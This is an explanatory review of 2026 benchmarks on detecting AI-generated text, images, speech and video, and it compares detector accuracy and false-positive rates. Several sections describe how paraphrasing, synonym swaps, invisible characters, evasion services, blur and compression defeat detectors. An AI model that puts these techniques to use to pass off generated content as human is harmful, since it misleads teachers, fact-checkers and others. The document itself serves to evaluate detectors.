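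Detectors also often have little text to work with. A social media company that suspects an account of being a bot can collect hundreds of posts, but a teacher usually has one essay. Earlier essays by the same student help only if the student used AI for those too. A longer essay may not help much either. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) found that Binoculars' scores separated human and AI text better as passages got longer, but the gains levelled off somewhere after 256 to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

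Detectors can be much less reliable on very short texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cut texts to 50 words while keeping the thresholds that flagged 1% of full-length human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR, a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing, detected more of the AI texts (74%, up from 24%) but also flagged 61% of the short human texts. Binoculars remained stable.

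Finally, rewriting can reduce the difference between AI and human text. If it changed the biased coin's rate of heads from 60% to 51%, AUROC after 1,000 tosses would fall from almost 1 to 0.67, and reaching 0.92 would take about 10,000 tosses. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, although longer passages still helped. However, an AI rewriter may not bring text closer to human writing, because it also tends to choose probable words.

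### Rewriting both human and AI text

Shill and Nandi rewrote both human and AI texts, whereas most tests of evasion rewrite only the AI text and compare it with untouched human writing. They used two public collections of texts from 2024 and nine detectors, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. The table gives results for paraphrasing in the larger collection. Three of the nine detectors were versions of Fast-DetectGPT, and the table includes only the strongest of these.

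| Detector | AI text flagged before | AI text flagged after | Human text flagged before | Human text flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 1% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 1% | 20% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| RoBERTa (trained on ChatGPT answers) | 23% | 19% | 1% | 7% |

When Shill and Nandi paraphrased both AI and human text, Binoculars became only slightly worse at catching the AI text but fourteen times as likely to flag the human text. The paraphrasing model evidently left its own traces in both. If they had paraphrased only the AI text, they would have missed this, and paraphrasing would have seemed to help the detector. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 when they compared paraphrased AI text with untouched human text, but it was 0.81 when they compared it with paraphrased human text.

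Suppose all the students in the 10,000-essay example ran their work through such software, and 1% of the essays were originally written by AI. At these rates, Binoculars would flag 68 of the 100 AI essays and 1,386 of the 9,900 human ones. Those 1,386 flags are false positives only if the school allows AI paraphrasing.

Swapping words for synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% and rarely made it flag human text, because the replacements were less predictable than the original words. The two trained classifiers, RADAR and RoBERTa, lost much less, but they had caught fewer than a quarter of the AI texts before the swaps. Character changes that readers can't see caused some of the worst errors, including a 62% false positive rate for Binoculars, but cleaning the text before scoring it reversed most of the damage.

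### Who wrote the original

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested whether detection of AI-rewritten text depends on who wrote the original, a human or an AI. For each of 1,800 human texts from news, fiction and the web, four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote that text, and rewrote the human original. The instructions asked for a faithful rewrite and did not mention detection. The table shows the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate on untouched human text.

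| Detector | Text written by AI | AI text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Detectors still caught most AI text after the same model had rewritten it, but they missed most human text that AI had rewritten. This may be because some of the human writer's choices survived, but the models also changed the human texts considerably more than their own, and Perrone and Romano could not separate the two explanations.

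Binoculars flagged 15% of AI-rewritten human text in Perrone and Romano's test and 14% of paraphrased human text in Shill and Nandi's. Perrone and Romano counted these flags as successful detections, while Shill and Nandi counted them as false positives. At these rates, a school that forbids AI rewriting would miss most of it if it relied on Binoculars, and a school that allows rewriting would wrongly flag about one in seven rewritten texts.

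### Why the results differ

Shportko and Verbitsky found that rewriting hurt detection much more. They put 201 AI texts through a commercial service that rewrites text to evade detectors, and added 201 human texts. Binoculars' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both misses and false flags, fell from 0.75 to 0.55. A RoBERTa classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.66, and a method based on five simple features, such as word length and punctuation, fell from 0.72 to 0.67. Combining all three methods gave the best score before rewriting, 0.81, but that fell to 0.67, a larger drop than for the classifier or the simple features alone.

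The study became widely available in May 2026, but Shill and Nandi cite it as a 2025 workshop paper. The scores before rewriting come from a much larger collection than the 402 texts, so part of each drop may reflect the choice of texts. Even so, a service designed for evasion probably removes more of the signal than an ordinary paraphraser, which would explain why Binoculars did so much worse here than in Shill and Nandi's test. *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026), published in *Computers and Education*, reports that a "hybrid editing strategy" let up to 88% of AI content escape detection. Because 88% is the maximum, the typical loss may have been much smaller.

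The *International Journal for Educational Integrity* published a more encouraging comparison in June 2026. Researchers tested Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram on 160 academic papers: 40 written by people, 40 written by AI, 40 that combined human and AI sections, and 40 combined papers with the AI sections rewritten to sound more like a student. NPR reported that Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of the 40 combined papers and 37 of the rewritten ones.

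The researchers used an AI prompt to rewrite the AI-generated papers, though NPR reported that a human had rewritten them. Pangram's three errors on these papers were probably less serious than they sound, because it estimated that at least 30% of every rewritten paper was AI-written. It seems to have misjudged the share of AI text in three papers without mistaking any of them for fully human work.

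The rewriting barely changed any of the four products' estimates of how much AI had written. AI had written about 46% of the average combined paper and 45% of the average rewritten one. Pangram's average estimates were 46% and 44%, and GPTZero's were 22% and 21%. Turnitin's and Copyleaks' estimates also changed by less than two percentage points. If GPT-4o, which wrote the AI sections, also did the rewriting, this result agrees with Perrone and Romano's finding that text remains detectable after a second pass through the same model. The texts were also full-length academic papers, which give a detector more evidence than a passage of a few hundred words.

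The choice of generator made a much bigger difference than rewriting. For the 40 papers written entirely by GPT-4o's deep research mode, which searches the web and compiles long reports, Pangram's average estimate was 86% AI, but GPTZero's and Copyleaks' were only 14%. Turnitin scored 21 of these papers 0% and put the other 19 in its "uncertain" range, below 20%. Shill and Nandi found the same pattern. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.0 on ChatGPT's text but 0.43 on text from MPT, an older open model, while the most damaging alteration lowered its overall AUROC by only 0.18.

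When Jabarian and Imas processed AI passages to sound human, Pangram missed far fewer of them than GPTZero did. Perrone and Romano, Shill and Nandi, and Shportko and Verbitsky tested no commercial detectors, so their results may understate how well the best commercial detectors perform.

Software did the rewriting in all four of these 2026 tests. A student who rewrites an AI draft by hand replaces the generator's word choices without adding traces of a second AI system, so Pangram's result of 37 out of 40 does not show how often it would catch that student.

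## Images, audio and video from new generators

The text detector Binoculars separated ChatGPT's output perfectly from human writing but failed on MPT's. The accuracy of image, audio and video detectors also depends on the generator, and several benchmarks from 2026 measure how much. These benchmarks use different kinds of test, and a detector can pass one kind and fail another. Some use clean files from new generators, while others use files that have been altered, for example by compression. One uses images that circulated online, where new generators, compression and small edits occur together.

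### The cues detectors learn

Many image generators make a small picture and then enlarge it by computing new pixels from existing ones. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values of 10, 40 and 20, and the generator fills each gap with the average of its neighbours. The row becomes 10, 25, 40, 30, 20. In a photograph, a pixel rarely equals the average of its neighbours because the camera's sensor adds noise. Real generators enlarge pictures in more complicated ways, but a detector called NPR looks for the same kind of relationship between neighbouring pixels. Other detectors use a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into coarse and fine patterns and measures the strength of each. A regularity in every second pixel shows up as an unusually strong fine pattern.

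Speech detectors examine the raw sound wave or its spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. Synthetic speech can have unnatural detail at high frequencies. Some video detectors treat single frames as photographs, while others look for inconsistent motion or shapes across frames.

Such cues depend on how a particular generator works. If the next generator enlarges pictures differently, the telltale averages disappear, and a detector that relies on them classifies every new image as real. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, argue that detectors tend to memorise the fingerprints of the generators in their training data, which soon become obsolete. Compression and resizing also destroy many of the finest traces.

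File formats can create false cues. If the AI images in a training set are PNG files and the photographs are JPEGs, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising JPEG compression, then fail when someone saves an AI image as a JPEG. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) includes a test in which file format doesn't indicate an image's origin. The paper's own detector, SaySee, did best in that test, but it was still weaker on the latest generators than on standard benchmarks.

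### New image generators

For *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney V7. They matched these by subject with an equal number of real images and saved all the images as JPEGs. They tested 15 detectors using their published weights, without any new training. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

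Eleven of the 15 detectors correctly classified more than 92% of the real images as real but caught fewer than 12% of the AI ones. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the scores barely separated the two groups. Some of these detectors do very well on images from earlier generators. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports average accuracies of about 97% on such images for NPR and another detector, AIDE.

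| Detector | Real images accepted | AI images caught | Accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99.3% | 0.1% | 49.7% | 87.1% |
| LTD | 96.3% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 87.1% |
| NPR | 98.1% | 5.4% | 51.8% | 70.5% |
| UnivFD | 54.8% | 50.9% | 52.9% | 78.5% |
| BSF | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 56.1% |

For the last column, Ding and colleagues retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection (12,660 images) and tested them on the rest. The team's own detector, MAFDNet, scored highest, at 88.5%. Several older designs still work when retrained on recent examples. Both the training and test sets included images from all 26 generators, so these results don't measure performance on unseen generators.

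The team ran a separate test of that kind, using images from two other collections. On nine generators absent from its training data, MAFDNet's accuracy ranged from 65.6% for Kolors to 81.6% for Qwen-Image-2512. Accuracy may be lower in real use, because a detector then has to deal with generators newer than those it was trained on, while some of the nine, such as FLUX.1, are older.

MAFDNet also wrongly flagged 26% of the real images in one of those two collections and 47% in the other. LTD, which had missed nearly all AI images before retraining, now caught 94% of those in the first collection but also flagged 90% of the real images. It had learned to recognise AIGI-26's real and AI images, but this did not transfer to images from another source.

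Giakoumoglou and colleagues report much better results for their detector, FOX. They built it by briefly fine-tuning DINOv3, a network that had learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures. Its mean AUROC was 0.974 across 14 generators it had not been trained on, and 0.907 on GPT-Image-2. On a further set of unseen generators, its AUROC rose from 0.950 to 0.997 when the team decided when to stop training by checking FOX on an unrelated collection of images rather than on images like its training data. Detectors therefore need not perform poorly on new generators, although many of the 14 are several years old.

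### New synthetic voices

Two 2026 studies of speech detection seem to contradict each other. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight public detection models on English and Spanish speech from ten systems, seven that read text aloud and three that convert one person's voice into another's. The best model had an equal error rate of 29.0% overall and 26.7% on clips with no added noise or compression. Four models had rates of 47% or more, which is about as bad as guessing or worse. None got below 41% on Seed-VC, one of the voice converters.

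*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.45% for its detector across 14 established test sets. Much of the gap between this and Sharma and Wang's results comes from the age of the training data relative to the test. Five of Sharma and Wang's eight models were trained on ASVspoof, a series of speech collections whose 2019 edition contains voices from systems built in 2018 or earlier, while most of the ten systems in their test date from 2025. Lin and colleagues trained their detector on about 4.6 million fake clips from 14 collections, some as recent as 2025, and tested it on sets from 2019 to 2024.

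Teffic-Audio's training data included the official training portions of several of the test sets. This overlap probably made its results look better, but it can't fully explain them, because the error rates were also low on two test sets that do not appear among the training collections: 1.3% on In-the-Wild and 0.3% on SONAR.

The training method matters as well as the data. AASIST, a small public detector, has an equal error rate of 32.8% on the same 14 sets. Lin and colleagues cut this to 15.7% by retraining the same design with their method. Neither study tested Teffic-Audio on the VoxENES voices, so its error rate on them is unknown.

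### Commercial speech detectors

Podonos, a company that evaluates speech technology, runs a leaderboard of audio deepfake detectors that includes commercial products. Its test has 4,524 short English clips in six file formats. Half of the clips come from about 25 AI systems, which Podonos does not fully list, and only Podonos has the labels. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the results of 29 October 2026 in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. All three work for Neural Defend, whose two detectors share first place.

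| System | Who ran it | Accuracy | Real speech flagged | AI speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | vendor | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pindrop | vendor | 95.1% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | Podonos | 98.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Hive | Podonos | 83.5% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | Podonos | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| AST (public, trained on ASVspoof 5) | Podonos | 56.8% | 69.0% | 17.4% |

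Thirteen of the 28 systems reached at least 95%. Nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%. One of those nine was AST, apparently the same model that did best in Sharma and Wang's test. Reality Defender's figures exclude the 17% of clips that it declined to judge.

The commercial results need some caution, and not only because a winner wrote them up. Podonos no longer runs the products itself, so most vendors process the clips on their own computers and send in the answers. Vendors also see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, so poor scores tend to go unpublished. The real speech comes from three well-known public collections. If a vendor trained on them, its detector may partly recognise their sound and do less well on an ordinary phone recording.

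Resemble's 98.1% is the best result Podonos obtained by running a commercial product itself. It supports the main finding that good commercial detectors far outperform most public ones on recent voices. Resemble's 2.5% false positive rate is still high for a bank that screens every caller. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the clips but had published no results for them as of the October release.

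### New video generators

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues introduced RA-Bench, which starts from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events. They gave nine video generators the first frame and a written description of each clip, and the generators produced 16,056 AI versions. This imitates someone who turns a real news picture into false footage. The team encoded all the clips with the same video codec and removed the sound from the AI ones.

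Seven detectors that had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 in earlier tests averaged 0.44 to 0.57 here, depending on the generator. At a 5% false positive rate, they caught on average between 3% and 8% of the AI clips, compared with 5% for random flagging.

The team also tried general-purpose AI models, which can describe and answer questions about video. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. GPT-5.5 caught fewer than 5% of the AI-generated clips because it labeled almost every clip as real.

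Skyra, a model trained specifically to detect AI video, appeared to do better, but it relied partly on a false cue in the timestamps of the 16 frames it receives from each clip. In Skyra's training data, a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was correlated with whether the clip was real or AI. One version of Skyra caught 34% of clips from the generator Wan2.2 when their lengths varied, and 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. When Liang, Ma and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the advantage on clips ending at exactly 5.00 seconds almost vanished, and Skyra's average balanced accuracy on RA-Bench fell from 68.5% to 54.4%.

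Human reviewers recognised 69% of the clips from the four open-source generators as AI, but only 53% of those from the five closed ones. They recognised 41% of the clips from Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook the same 633 AI clips for real footage. On those clips, Gemini's balanced accuracy was about 55% and the seven detectors' mean AUROC was 0.475, both close to chance.

### Compression, blur and sharing

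Altering a file can defeat a detector, even one trained on the generator's output. MAFDNet stayed ahead of other detectors on AIGI-26 under mild to moderate JPEG compression. But blurring removes the fine texture it relies on. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cut its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and a two-pixel blur reduced it to near chance.

MP3 compression had a similar effect on speech. It raised the equal error rate of the best detector in Sharma and Wang's test from 26.7% to 48.4%, probably by removing high-frequency detail. White noise seemed to help the same detector, lowering the rate to as little as 17.4%. However, the collection contains noisy versions of only the synthetic speech. The detector may have treated the noise as a sign of AI, in which case it would also flag a real person on a noisy line. Shill and Nandi found the same problem in tests that paraphrase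 only the AI text.

Training on altered files can make a detector much more robust. Lin and colleagues added compression, echo, background noise and gaps like those in internet calls to their training clips. This reduced Teffic-Audio's equal error rate from 5.4% to 1.45%, a larger gain than from any other step in their method. On the ASVspoof 5 test set, the rate fell from 13.6% to 1.4%.

Detectors' performance fell most on video. Liang, Ma and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing a clip on social media and tested five setups of models fine-tuned to detect AI video: two versions of Skyra, each with either times or frame numbers, and BusterX++. The full simulation cut their average detection rate from 46% to 1.4%. Fact-checkers usually see a video only after people have shared it, so the second figure better reflects the conditions they work in.

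### Images that have circulated online

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images for *WildAIGC-Bench* from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers included an AI image only if there was evidence of AI use, such as an admission by its creator or the original photograph. Most other test collections take their images straight from a generator or from people who openly share AI art.

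All ten conventional image detectors did worse here than on eight earlier benchmarks. PE-518, which the team had trained, fell from an average balanced accuracy of 95% on the earlier benchmarks to 61%. It wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the real photographs but caught only 23% of the fakes. The 95% was somewhat inflated because PE-518 had trained on part of one of the eight benchmarks. These images combine unfamiliar generators, compression and small edits, any of which could have contributed to the drop.

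General-purpose AI models had a mean balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 58% for the conventional detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 79%. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs. If only 1% of the pictures a newsroom checked were fake, about seven in ten of Gemini's flags would be wrong.

These models can use knowledge that a pixel detector lacks. For example, Kimi K3 flagged a fake of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 accepted it because the lighting and terrain looked right. The models also use whatever surrounds a picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the fakes both as they were posted online and cropped to the picture. Cropping raised the conventional detectors' average detection rate by 5 percentage points but lowered the general-purpose models' rate by 13. Their rate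 fell by 45 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a Sora watermark, and text about the supposed event.

Some of the general-purpose models' success therefore comes from reading labels, which a forger can crop out. The models may also have seen some of these images, or articles debunking them, during training. Neither advantage would help with a new fake about an event that has just happened.

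The models usually missed small edits. The collection includes 20 edited pictures paired with their originals, and in 17 of the pairs, most of the 24 models tested called both versions real. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No model both called that original real and flagged the edited version.

Pairing a conventional detector with a general-purpose model such as Gemini improved on the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 combinations. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten conventional detectors missed, and B-Free, the best of those detectors, caught 79 that Gemini missed. But a pair that flags an image whenever either detector does also produces the false alarms of both.

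WildAIGC-Bench can include only fakes that someone has already exposed or admitted to. People may still mistake the most convincing fakes for real photographs, so the true detection rate for circulating fakes could be lower than the rate measured on the benchmark.

### Commercial image and video tools

AIGI-26, WildAIGC-Bench and RA-Bench include no specialised commercial detectors. The speech results suggest that this omission matters, because the best commercial products did far better than most public models, though other commercial products did poorly. A company that retrains its image detector every month might avoid much of the failure on AIGI-26, but these benchmarks don't test whether it would.

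Two other studies do use commercial image detectors. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) tests Sightengine, AI or Not, and Hive on AI-made misinformation, such as fake screenshots of news sites and shopping orders. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses Winston.AI and Illuminarty, alongside two research detectors, to examine the risks of a newer type of image generator. Both have a narrower purpose than comparing products across everyday photographs and many generators. There is even less independent evidence on commercial video detectors, with little beyond the EBU's brief trial of Nvidia's demo.
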